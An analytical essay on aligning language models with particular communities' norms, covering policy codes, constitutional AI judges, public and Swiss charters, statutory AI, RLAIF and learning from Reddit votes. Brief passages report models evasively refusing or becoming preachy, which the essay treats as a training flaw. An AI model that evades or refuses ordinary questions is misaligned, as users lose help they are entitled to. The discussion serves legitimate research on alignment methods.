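The team set each model's threshold so that at least 95% of the accounts it flagged as risky were risky. At that precision, the model trained on the policies caught 71.3% of risky accounts, and the other model caught 56.2%. Training on general text about fraud instead produced no gain, so the policies seem to have mattered. But overall accuracy was almost the same for both models, at about 84%, so the benefit was confined to decisions that required high confidence.

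Wu and colleagues also tested a model trained on the corpus but not on labelled examples. It produced policy codes such as "P-0" instead of verdicts, which fits IBM's argument that a model can learn the contents of a code without learning to apply it. The system's need for thousands of labelled cases also weakens the claim that a code removes the need for human judgements. And the model only classified accounts, which is a different task from writing an answer that members of a community would welcome.

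### Criteria missing from the rules

A written code can only teach a model the norms that somebody wrote down. *Decoding the Rule Book* tested how far written rules explain moderators' decisions, using comments from 97 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. Moderators had removed half of the comments in the sample, and models had to identify which ones. The study scored the models by F1, which is 1 for a model that finds every removed comment and flags no others.

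A small model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules, so on average the rules did not help. One explanation is that about 70% of violations involve widely recognised problems such as insults and spam, which ChatGPT could already detect without the rules. The other is that moderators apply criteria that a reader cannot infer from the rules.

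The comparison is somewhat biased against the rules because the two prompts set different tasks. Given only the name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete a comment, whereas given the rules, it had to decide whether they prohibited the comment. If a moderator chose to leave up a mild violation, ChatGPT could be marked wrong in the second case even if it had applied the rules correctly.

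The rules helped in some subreddits, but not enough to match the model trained on removals. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, while that model reached 0.82. A second model trained on removals, designed to let researchers see which phrases it associates with removal, gave "should I use" a high score. This is probably because a written rule bans separate threads about a member's own team. If so, the rules contained the criterion, but it was hard to recognise without examples. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which common rules against incivility or low-quality comments don't clearly cover.

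These findings are a serious problem for treating a code as a full description of a community's norms, but some unwritten criteria may not deserve to be copied. In about a third of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80% of the comments containing the word "mod". When the researchers had chatbots write 50 neutral comments that mentioned moderators, 16 of 60 trained models flagged all 50. Members might well reject a rule against mentioning moderators if someone proposed it openly, and a written code gives them that chance.

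A more basic limitation is that forum rules mostly forbid things and, as the earlier comparison of rules and approval showed, contain little about what members like. A model trained only on such rules could avoid every violation and still write answers that nobody in the group finds useful.

### Amending the code and adding cases

Defenders of written codes can reply that a group is free to add whatever is missing. If the moderators of r/Games want to remove complaints about companies, they can write a rule and attach examples of what is and isn't acceptable. IBM's code already includes questions and sample situations, and developers can use Alignment Studio's fourth case, in which both models break the policy, to see where to add more. PALMS similarly added examples after finding weak spots.

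IBM has since built tools for this kind of revision. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each policy has a version number and lists what a reply may and may not contain. This format allows different rules on the same subject in different places. In one example, a tourist chatbot may explain the legal drinking age in one jurisdiction but may only suggest non-alcoholic alternatives in another.

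Baracaldo and colleagues gave 102 draft policies to five legal and technical specialists, who merged duplicates and resolved conflicts. A sixth person, with real authority in the company, approved or rejected the results, and 80 policies remained. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the files into Word to edit them. This suggests that people without programming skills can maintain a code in a form suitable for training, although these were paid specialists and most forums rely on volunteers. The researchers also trained adapters on data generated from the policies but do not report how well the adapters complied.

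A model that has already learned a document does not change when the document is amended. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained models on artificial business policies with many nested conditions, then tested them when the rules changed. On the most complex policies, a model trained with their best method, which used 30,000 worked examples, completed 47% of tasks without seeing the policy. The figure fell to 25% when new instructions overrode some of the rules, and to 5% when they replaced the whole policy. The original model, with the policy in its prompt, completed 53%.

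These were tool-using tasks with a single correct result, and a conversational norm may be easier to revise. Still, a developer probably cannot rely on a note in the prompt to cancel a rule the model learned in training. The developer would have to generate new examples and retrain the model, or keep changeable rules out of the training data. Wu and colleagues did the latter, training their model on the slow-changing reasoning, such as why a certain behaviour counts as fraud, and handling changes in strictness by adjusting the threshold or with light fine-tuning.

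Somebody also has to notice that a case is missing before adding it. The support group could list the answer that praises a user's willpower as a bad example, but it would probably think to do so only after a member saw such an answer and objected.

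## The case for a constitution and an AI judge

A written code teaches a model only about the cases that somebody thought of, but a constitution can cover others because it consists of general principles that an AI judge applies to whatever the model writes. The eating disorder support group might adopt the principle "Choose the response that does not treat weight loss as an achievement". The judge could then mark down an answer that praises a user's willpower, even if no member had seen such an answer before.

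Members can also change a norm easily by editing a sentence and having the judge label the data again. They don't have to compare thousands of answers, and they can see what the model is supposed to learn. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argued in *Constitutional AI* (2022), nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when a developer publishes them.

These advantages are worth little if the judge reads the principles differently from the group, or if the trained model doesn't follow them.

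### One answer through the loop

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Such a model will help with almost anything. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack.

The model then critiques this draft, following a prewritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Following a second instruction, it revises the answer to remove the harmful content. The new answer leaves out the app, advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

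Each principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round. Every prompt went through four rounds, though the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, revisions made without critiques were about as harmless, but the researchers kept the critiques because they make the process easier to inspect.

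The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the original questions and revised answers, without the drafts and critiques, so that it learns to give the better wifi answer straight away. Bai and colleagues had about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about 42,000 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. The training data also included ordinary helpful answers, to keep the model useful.

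The fine-tuned model then generates two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the judge, receives the conversation, both answers and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Suppose one wifi answer explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while the other is only "I can't answer that". The judge might give the first answer a probability of 80%.

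A reward model is trained on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF. The language model itself never has to be trained on the constitution as a document, which is one difference from midtraining.

Using probabilities instead of simple verdicts mattered. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 80% fits best when the rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, but a label of 100% has no best fit because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. They got better results by limiting the labels to between 40 and 60%. By the formula from the discussion of averaging, if β is 0.1 and the SFT model writes both answers equally often, a label of 80% leads to odds of about a million to one in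 favor of the preferred answer, and a label of 60% to odds of about 58 to one.

The AI judge decided only which answers were less harmful. The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer, so AI labels made up a little over half of its data. The model that wrote the first drafts had also learned from human feedback. A support group that used this method would set its own standard for harm, but its model would still learn what counts as helpful from crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could also drop the human helpfulness labels, but they left this for later work.

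In tests with crowdworkers, the constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than RLHF models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also explained their objections, whereas the RLHF models often dodged sensitive questions. The test somewhat favoured the constitutional models, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion. The workers whose labels trained the RLHF models had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Still, Anthropic's change of mind about evasive answers supports one argument for a constitution, which is that rewriting a few principles is easier than buying new human labels.

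Some overtrained models became preachy, or responded to most hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help. But members of a support group would probably notice such stock phrases quickly, while an AI judge might keep rewarding them.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Bai and colleagues had chosen their principles ad hoc. They suggested that more people should help refine them, and that developers should adapt them to each model's purpose and the place where it is used. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with members of the American public.

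The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and requests that this kind of training cannot fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

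They kept the statements with broad support across the sample's two opinion groups and merged those that overlapped. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. They then reworded each statement as an instruction for a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles, and the other used Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

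The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions the accompanying text does not answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, which include age, religion, nationality and physical appearance. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The two models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful.

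This experiment compared the public's constitution with Anthropic's, not with RLHF. Both models learned from an AI judge and from the same human data on helpfulness. The results therefore suggest that the public's principles led to less bias than Anthropic's did, but they do not show that a constitution works better than human raters.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the public model behaves as the participants wanted, although some of the answers suggest that it may. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model set out the scientific evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

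On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often refused to give opinions, in line with its principles on impartiality. If so, the participants did not want a chatbot that shared their views. A constitution records how people want a model to behave, which can be quite different from how they behave themselves. Training on the same people's posts might produce a much more opinionated model.

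### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is a family of open language models built mainly by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team wrote a constitution, the Swiss AI Charter, and used it in training the models.

The charter has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each, and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. The articles cover:

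1. response quality
2. knowledge and reasoning standards
3. respectful communication
4. preventing harm
5. resolving value conflicts
6. the limits of professional competence
7. collective decision-making
8. autonomy and personal boundaries
9. long-term orientation and sustainability
10. human agency
11. the AI's identity and limits

Article 10, for instance, requires that people keep ultimate control, that the system pursue no interests of its own, and that its answers not encourage unhealthy dependence.

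The team asked 163 Swiss residents to what extent chatbots should follow each article, and analysed answers from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed. This figure was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article under which a chatbot may educate people but should not give advice that requires a professional licence. When neutral answers are included, average agreement was about 91%.

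Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. This seems generous, since few people anywhere would object to clear and accurate answers, and the survey had no comparison group from another country. Residents rated finished articles, whereas the Americans on Polis could write their own statements. When residents ranked the articles by importance, they placed collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss article, relatively low. The team does plan to open the charter to wider revision.

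#### Which prompts the charter governed

The charter applied only to controversial prompts. A language model, Qwen3-32B, classified a training prompt as controversial if the right answer depends on a person's ideological commitments. About 73,000 prompts, or 16%, met this criterion. For the other 381,000, the team used an existing reward model, trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI systems had curated together. General preference data therefore shaped most of the model's behaviour.

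The two sets are also hard to tell apart. The classifier matched volunteers' labels 73% of the time, and pairs of volunteers agreed on only 66% of prompts. This could be a serious problem for a small community. A classifier may label a question about how little someone can safely eat as purely factual. The question would then go to the general reward model, which might well favour the calorie range, and the support group's most important norm would never be applied.

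#### From the judge's scores to training

For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B also served as the judge. It received the full charter, a question and an answer, with an instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 50% for a 7, 30% for an 8 and 20% for a 6 would give a score of 7.1. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

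To check the judge, the team had the same model make a good answer worse in several steps, then tested whether the judge's scores matched the order of the steps. This shows that the judge can detect deliberate damage, but not whether Swiss residents would agree with it about which of two decent answers fits the charter better.

The training method is called quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). For each prompt, the SFT model writes ten reference answers. The quantile reward of any answer, written R, is the share of those ten that it equals or beats. Training then minimises the average of this loss:

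(R − β × log Z − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the SFT model))²

where Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

The last part is the same log ratio as in RLHF and DPO. The loss is zero when the new model has multiplied the answer's probability by e^(R/β) / Z, so each answer's rank sets a target for how much its probability should change. If β is 1, an answer that equals or beats nine of the ten should become about 1.4 times as likely, and one that equals or beats only two should become about 0.7 times as likely. Apertus used a much smaller β, which averaged about 0.03 after adjustment for answer length. At that value, training makes an answer more likely only if it matches or beats roughly 90% of the SFT model's answers.

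DPO uses only which of two answers is better, while QRPO also uses how good each answer is relative to what the model normally writes. The two performed similarly on the smaller Apertus model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. Because only the ranking counts, a judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 does no harm. But the ranking doesn't show whether an answer breaks the charter, so if all ten reference answers do, the least bad still receives the top reward. Comparing answers in pairs, as Bai and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

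### Whether the trained model follows the principles

The Swiss survey measured what people thought of the charter's text, but testing whether the trained model follows it requires examining the model's answers. The Apertus report includes a "constitutional harms test" with nine classes of risk, such as enabling discrimination and responding badly to self-harm. Even a good result would reveal little about whether the model follows the articles on collective decisions or long-term thinking. It would also be hard to attribute that result to the judge, because the fine-tuning data contained 226 questions and answers about the charter and the recommended system prompt includes a summary of it.

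In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested another model one principle at a time. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B on about 11,000 conversations, with labels based on 58 principles from Anthropic. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the original's and picked the one that better fitted a given principle. The trained model won 45.5% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if training had made no difference, so by this measure it followed its constitution slightly less well than the original did.

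The trained model's win rate varied widely around the average. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but only 26% on friendliness and 23% on ethical sensitivity. It also improved on standard safety tests. Perhaps training mainly made the model more guarded, and so better at following prohibitions but somewhat less warm. That would suit a forum whose rules are a list of things not to say, but it would be a poor result for a support group.

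This is weak evidence against constitutional AI in general, because the judge was small, the training skipped critique and revision, and every training conversation came from a dataset about harm. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that a constitution of 15 of the 58 principles did about as well as the full one, so a group may not need a long document.

A much larger model gives a more encouraging result, at least for one value. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters used custom constitutions to realign open models with its own values. Snowdon, the company's version of Qwen3.5, scored 85.3% on political neutrality, up from 51.5% for the original. Its average across benchmarks hardly changed, but its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. The company's main model, Thomson, scored 97.3% on neutrality and 93.4% under adversarial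 testing, so a large drop may be avoidable.

Political neutrality is only one value, and Thomson Reuters is not a typical community. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run for the large Thomson model at under $450,000, but the cost of the whole programme, including staff and reusable research, at about $40 million.

### Existing law in the critique loop

A group that wants a constitution could also start from rules that already bind it. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) replaced the handwritten principles with articles of the French penal code. They argue that laws express collective values explicitly and that using them requires no new human labels. Laws also have a claim to democratic authority that a company's principles lack.

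In their system, a language model first sorts the user's prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. The researchers had chosen relevant articles for each theme. For confidential information, for example, they used Article 226-13, which punishes people who reveal secrets entrusted to them through their work. A second model answers the prompt, critiques its answer using those articles and revises it once.

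Delage and colleagues compared this with the critique and revision loop from constitutional AI, using 1,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of harmful answers was as follows:

| Model | Original answers | After constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
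| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long, since it needs one round of revision where the other method used four.

The law may account for only part of this improvement. Statutory AI matched its principles to the prompt, while constitutional AI drew them at random. Statutory AI's revision instruction was also more demanding, and ruled out encouraging anything harmful "even in a fictional or creative context", which matters a good deal for prompts of this kind. A fair test would match handwritten principles to the prompt and use the same revision instruction. The sample also left out prompts outside the five themes, for which the system has no articles to apply.

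The effect on usefulness is also unclear. The judges gave each method a second score meant to account for usefulness, but in every row of the results, this score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, so it adds no information. Early versions of the system came across as strict and almost rude, so the researchers had to add a request for empathy.

Delage and colleagues also did not train a model. Their loop revises answers while the model is in use, and they leave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to future work. Criminal law sets a minimum that every community in a country shares, so it provides no basis for treating the doctors' forum and the support group differently when a calorie range is legal in both. The more useful idea for communities may be the matching step, which a forum could apply to its own rules. A question about dieting would bring up the rule on numbers,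 so the critique would not depend on a random draw to select that rule.

### Whether an AI judge can replace raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. The important questions are then how close the two probabilities are and how the difference affects the trained model.

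Collecting more labels does not reduce this difference. Suppose 80% of the support group prefer an answer without a calorie range, but the judge picks that answer 40% of the time. A million labels from the judge would estimate the 40% very precisely, but the reward model would still favour the answer with the calorie range.

Bai and colleagues combined AI labels with critiques and revisions in their experiments, which made the effect of the labels hard to isolate. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of AI and human labels at Google. They had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs that people had labeled in existing datasets, trained one small model on each set of labels, and asked people to evaluate the results.

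| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two models directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

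The judge's choice could depend on which answer came first, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The largest model used as a judge agreed with human raters on 78% of the summaries, and the smallest on 63%. Human raters agreed with each other on 73 to 77% of summaries in the same dataset. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because its test included only summaries on which the human rater had been confident. The judge's best agreement with human raters was 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

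These models are very old, and today's judges are probably better at predicting what a typical rater would say. But the experiment tested agreement with general raters on general tasks, and the judge's prompts didn't include any community's constitution. Lee and colleagues also tried a dataset of Reddit preferences, but after they corrected for answer length, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over the SFT model. They warned that training can amplify a judge's biases, and recommended trained human experts as the standard for medicine and law.

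#### Judges and particular groups

Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how often an AI judge using a single principle makes the same choices as people. They gave Llama 3 8B 185 principles, one at a time, and had it judge 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked a winner, including some from PRISM and Reddit. The judge agreed with the human choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

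Not all of this is due to the judge. Someone who picked an answer because it was clear was not applying a principle about medical advice, so that principle's score of 51% is unsurprising. A whole constitution might do better than its average principle. Principles worded as seeking something good also had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles worded as avoiding something bad. In the adherence test, however, the trained models did better on prohibitions. A group might therefore choose positive wording for the judge but get a model that has mostly learned what to avoid.

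In CommunityBench, models had to pick the reply a Reddit community preferred, which is closer to a judge's job. Even the best model was usually wrong. The models were given a short profile of the community rather than a constitution, but the result suggests that describing a group to a model does not reliably make it choose as the group would.

The judge's own leanings matter most in cases the constitution doesn't cover. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which infers principles that might explain people's preferences, used two prompts for its judge. One let the model fill gaps in the constitution with what it had already learned about human preferences, and the other discouraged this. Most constitutions have many gaps, and a model's general idea of human preferences probably resembles a typical rater's. Most of the models in the Community Alignment survey leaned towards secular values,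 so if a religious community's constitution doesn't mention faith, the judge could prefer the secular answer to a question about grief.

None of these studies compared the judgments of an AI judge using a community's own constitution with those of the community's members, the comparison that matters most here.

### The collapse of a small model

Communities with little money are likely to use small models, and one attempt to apply constitutional AI to a small model went wrong. In *Constitution or Collapse*, Zhang (2025) tried the method on Llama 3 8B, which is less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's original model. The model critiqued and revised its own answers using Anthropic's principles, and Zhang then trained it on about 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o judged pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang used those judgments to train the model further with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

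The training made the model safer, reducing the share of hostile prompts that succeeded from 71% to 42%. But its score for general conversation dropped by 9.8%, with most of the loss in the second turn. The model also developed a fault where it would end an answer by wishing the user a great day, then keep repeating the wish.

Zhang traced this to the first stage. Many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the model learned from them to repeat itself. Neither the judge nor the constitution caused the problem. Zhang suggests having a stronger model clean the revisions before training, which seems likely to work, though Zhang did not test it. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one model of one size, particularly when the known cause is a flaw in the data.

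A community could avoid the problem by having a stronger model write the revisions, much as IBM used larger models to write examples from its code of conduct. But the data would then reflect more of the stronger model's own habits.

### What members can still do

Defenders of AI judges can fairly object to comparing them with thousands of careful judgements by a support group's own members, because a group can rarely collect that many. The realistic alternative is often a panel of contractors who have never visited the group and who agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time. An AI judge given the group's principles might do better.

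Members could then spend their time checking the judge. If two members each compare the same 200 pairs of answers at a minute per pair, they need less than seven hours in total, compared with 50 hours for the 3,000 single comparisons in the earlier estimate. If the judge agrees with a member on 70% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. How often the two members agree with each other shows how much better a judge could reasonably do. If both reject an answer that the judge prefers, they can look for a principle that is missing or badly worded, add or reword it, and run the judge again.

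The group's choices can also correct the AI judge's labels directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data and provably recovers human preferences under certain conditions. For a community, the human data would have to come from its own members, since labels from general raters would pull the model back towards the typical rater's preferences.

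A sample of 200 is too small to catch rare failures. If one question in a hundred comes from someone in immediate danger, the sample will contain about two such questions. The group would need to write more of these cases and ask its most experienced members to judge them.

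## The case for learning from what a community writes and accepts

A constitution only works for a group that can put its norms into words, and many groups have never tried. Kumar and colleagues note that most of the 187 subreddits in their dataset have no description of their norms. Forums like these probably can't pay raters either, but they do have years of posts that members have judged. When someone in the eating disorder support group posts a calorie count, a moderator deletes it. A reply that asks how the person is feeling might get upvotes and a thank-you, while one that praises their willpower gets neither. Members have already produced these acceptance signals, and nobody has to explain the reasons behind them.

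Some of those reasons may be very hard to explain. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on stories and jokes, citations of academic papers and editors' picks. For each kind of judgement, they compared two models. One was given only each text's scores on a list of written criteria, which language models had proposed and applied. The other was also given the text.

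On r/WritingPrompts, where members post short stories, the model with the criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time. The model that read the stories did so 79.2% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, the criteria captured 16.5 of the 29.2 points by which the second model beat chance, or about 57%. Removing signals unrelated to the writing, such as the time of posting, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Across the whole dataset, community votes were the hardest kind of judgement to capture in written criteria, and experts' selections were the easiest.

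One exception was r/Jokes, where written criteria captured about 85% of what was predictable. Members might also write better criteria than a language model does, and the dataset covers creative and professional work but not peer support. Still, the result supports learning from votes where members agree about what is good but can't say why.

### Fine-tuning on a community's posts

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on what members have written. An early example, *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's small GPT-2 model on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored how positive the results were. The researchers used these scores to predict which party's supporters felt warmer towards each of 30 public figures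 and groups. The predictions matched a national survey 97% of the time.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Answering "Democrats" every time would have been right for 70% of the list. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned each name was right 93% of the time, and the difference between 93% and 97% is about one item. In addition, around two-thirds of the tweets the models generated were copied from the training data.

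Chu and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the six Twitter communities described at the start, which formed around dieting and body image. They removed links, hashtags and emojis, then kept up to 10,000 tweets from each community, choosing those most predictable to a language model. Two communities had only about 3,000. They paired each tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and added 52,000 general instructions with answers so that the model could still do other things. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on this data took about three hours per community on four graphics processors.

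They compared each fine-tuned model with an ordinary Llama 3 that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt, each cut to 20 tokens. Both models wrote tweets on 27 topics, such as fasting. To avoid rewarding copying, the researchers threw out generated tweets that closely matched real ones. They then compared the rest with the community's own tweets in four ways:

- **Authenticity.** A classifier that had learned to tell the six communities apart scored 0.53 (F1) on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's. An annotator who knew these communities saw one tweet from each model and preferred the fine-tuned one in 248 of 300 cases. In meaning, the fine-tuned tweets were closer to the real ones for five communities, but for the one about weight loss drugs they were more than twice as far away as the prompted model's.
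- **Emotion.** The mix of emotions was closer to the real mix for most communities.
- **Toxicity.** The spread of toxicity scores was also closer for most communities.
- **Harm.** Chu and colleagues report that fine-tuning better reproduced the kinds of harmful content in each community. But two annotators agreed on a category of harm for only 41 of 360 tweets, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

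A few thousand posts are therefore enough to make a model sound like a particular community. The effect may go beyond style. When the fine-tuned models answered part of a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, the one trained on the community that glorifies thinness scored 45 on one measure of risk, and the one trained on its critics scored 13. No members of either group took the questionnaire, so nobody knows how close the models' scores are to theirs.

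However, all these tests measured how closely a model resembles a community. A support group wants a model that answers a frightened newcomer well, and one that tweets like an average member may not do that. If a community has harmful norms, a model that closely resembles it will reproduce them.

Prompted models have improved since 2024, but they still have trouble predicting how a particular community will react. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) had two of Google's Gemini models comment on news articles from 2020 as members of 207 subreddits. Giving the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a subreddit's name brought its overall mix of attitudes much closer to the real one. For individual articles, its attitude matched the community's 63% of the time with the name and 59% without. The name made its tone more accurate in 95 subreddits and less accurate in 75. Some of the error is unavoidable,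 since even the most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time.

Wen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning still beats prompting by as much as Chu and colleagues found. The comparison should be getting easier to run, because *RedditPersona* (2026) provides code for turning raw Reddit posts into fine-tuning data and training adapters on it.

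A more basic weakness of fine-tuning on posts is that it makes every post in the data more likely, including those members disliked. A developer could keep only the popular posts, but the model would still not learn what the group rejects. This may be why Kumar and colleagues saw little benefit from subreddit names until they trained on pairs of better and worse comments.

### Turning votes into comparisons

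Upvotes can supply such pairs, but raw scores are misleading because early comments get more readers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released with a model trained on it and last updated in 2023, corrects for this using timing. Suppose one comment appears at nine in the morning and gets 20 points, while another appears at noon and gets 60. The later comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes, so the dataset records it as the better one. If the morning comment had scored higher, the reason might have been visibility, so the dataset would leave the pair out. This rule produced about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, history and legal advice.

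Both comments in a pair must have a score of at least 2, which means even the losing comment had some support. So the data shows which of two acceptable answers members liked more, but very little about what they forbid. This would be a serious gap for the support group, because moderators would delete comments with calorie counts before members could vote on them. *Decoding the Rule Book* found that models can learn a forum's moderation criteria from past removals, and a developer could fill the gap by using removed comments as the worse answers in pairs. This would work only if the forum keeps deleted comments.

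Votes are also not independent judgements, because Reddit displays scores publicly and a high score attracts more upvotes. The resulting preference may differ from what members would choose if they voted privately or talked it over first.

Even so, models can learn a lot from votes. The dataset's creators report that a fairly small model predicts the preferred comment 72 to 73% of the time overall, and 65 to 80% in individual subreddits. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, so votes from a cooking forum would not help much in training a model for a support group.

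Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, did better still with a model trained on votes from 45 subreddits. It predicted the preferred comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had no training on the votes. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, likewise found that trained models were better than prompted models at recognising the comments a community values.

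Li and colleagues also tried to make the learned preferences easier to inspect. They had a large model rewrite comments to be, for example, more or less polite, funny or empathetic, and used the rewrites to train small models that detect 19 such attributes. The main model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in each subreddit. Long answers mattered in r/AskHistorians, for instance, and supportiveness mattered in r/raisedbynarcissists. Members can check these weights, but only roughly, because the actual correlation between wordiness and approval in r/AskHistorians was just 0.12.

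A model that is trained once and left running may become less accurate over time. Li and colleagues trained a model on comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3% when they tested it on comments from January 2023. The accuracy of a simpler model without information about dates fell from 80.9% to 56.2%. Most communities' norms probably don't change that much in a month, so perhaps the models had partly learned which topics and jokes were popular in 2022.

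A group would therefore need fresh votes from time to time. A group that runs its own forum has its own records, but an outside developer may struggle to get recent votes. Li and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both relied on archives from early 2023 that they describe as the last licensed public Reddit data.

### Density as a substitute for votes

Some communities have no votes, or too few to compare. For these, Gerard and Volkova propose density-guided response optimisation (DGRO), which needs only replies that the community has accepted. They count a reply as accepted if it stayed up and got some engagement, such as likes, reposts or further replies. They reason that a new reply probably fits the community's norms if it resembles many accepted replies to similar posts.

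To measure resemblance, they use an embedding, which turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They embed every post in the collection and every accepted reply. Given a new post, they find the 150 most similar old posts and look at the replies to those. A candidate reply then gets a density score, which is high if many of these accepted replies are nearby:

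density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−(distance from x to reply j)² / 2σ²)

Here k is the number of accepted replies, the sum runs over all of them, and σ sets how quickly a reply's contribution shrinks with distance from the candidate. Gerard and Volkova base σ on the median distance between replies. In each training pair, the candidate with the higher density is treated as the better answer. The developer then trains the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

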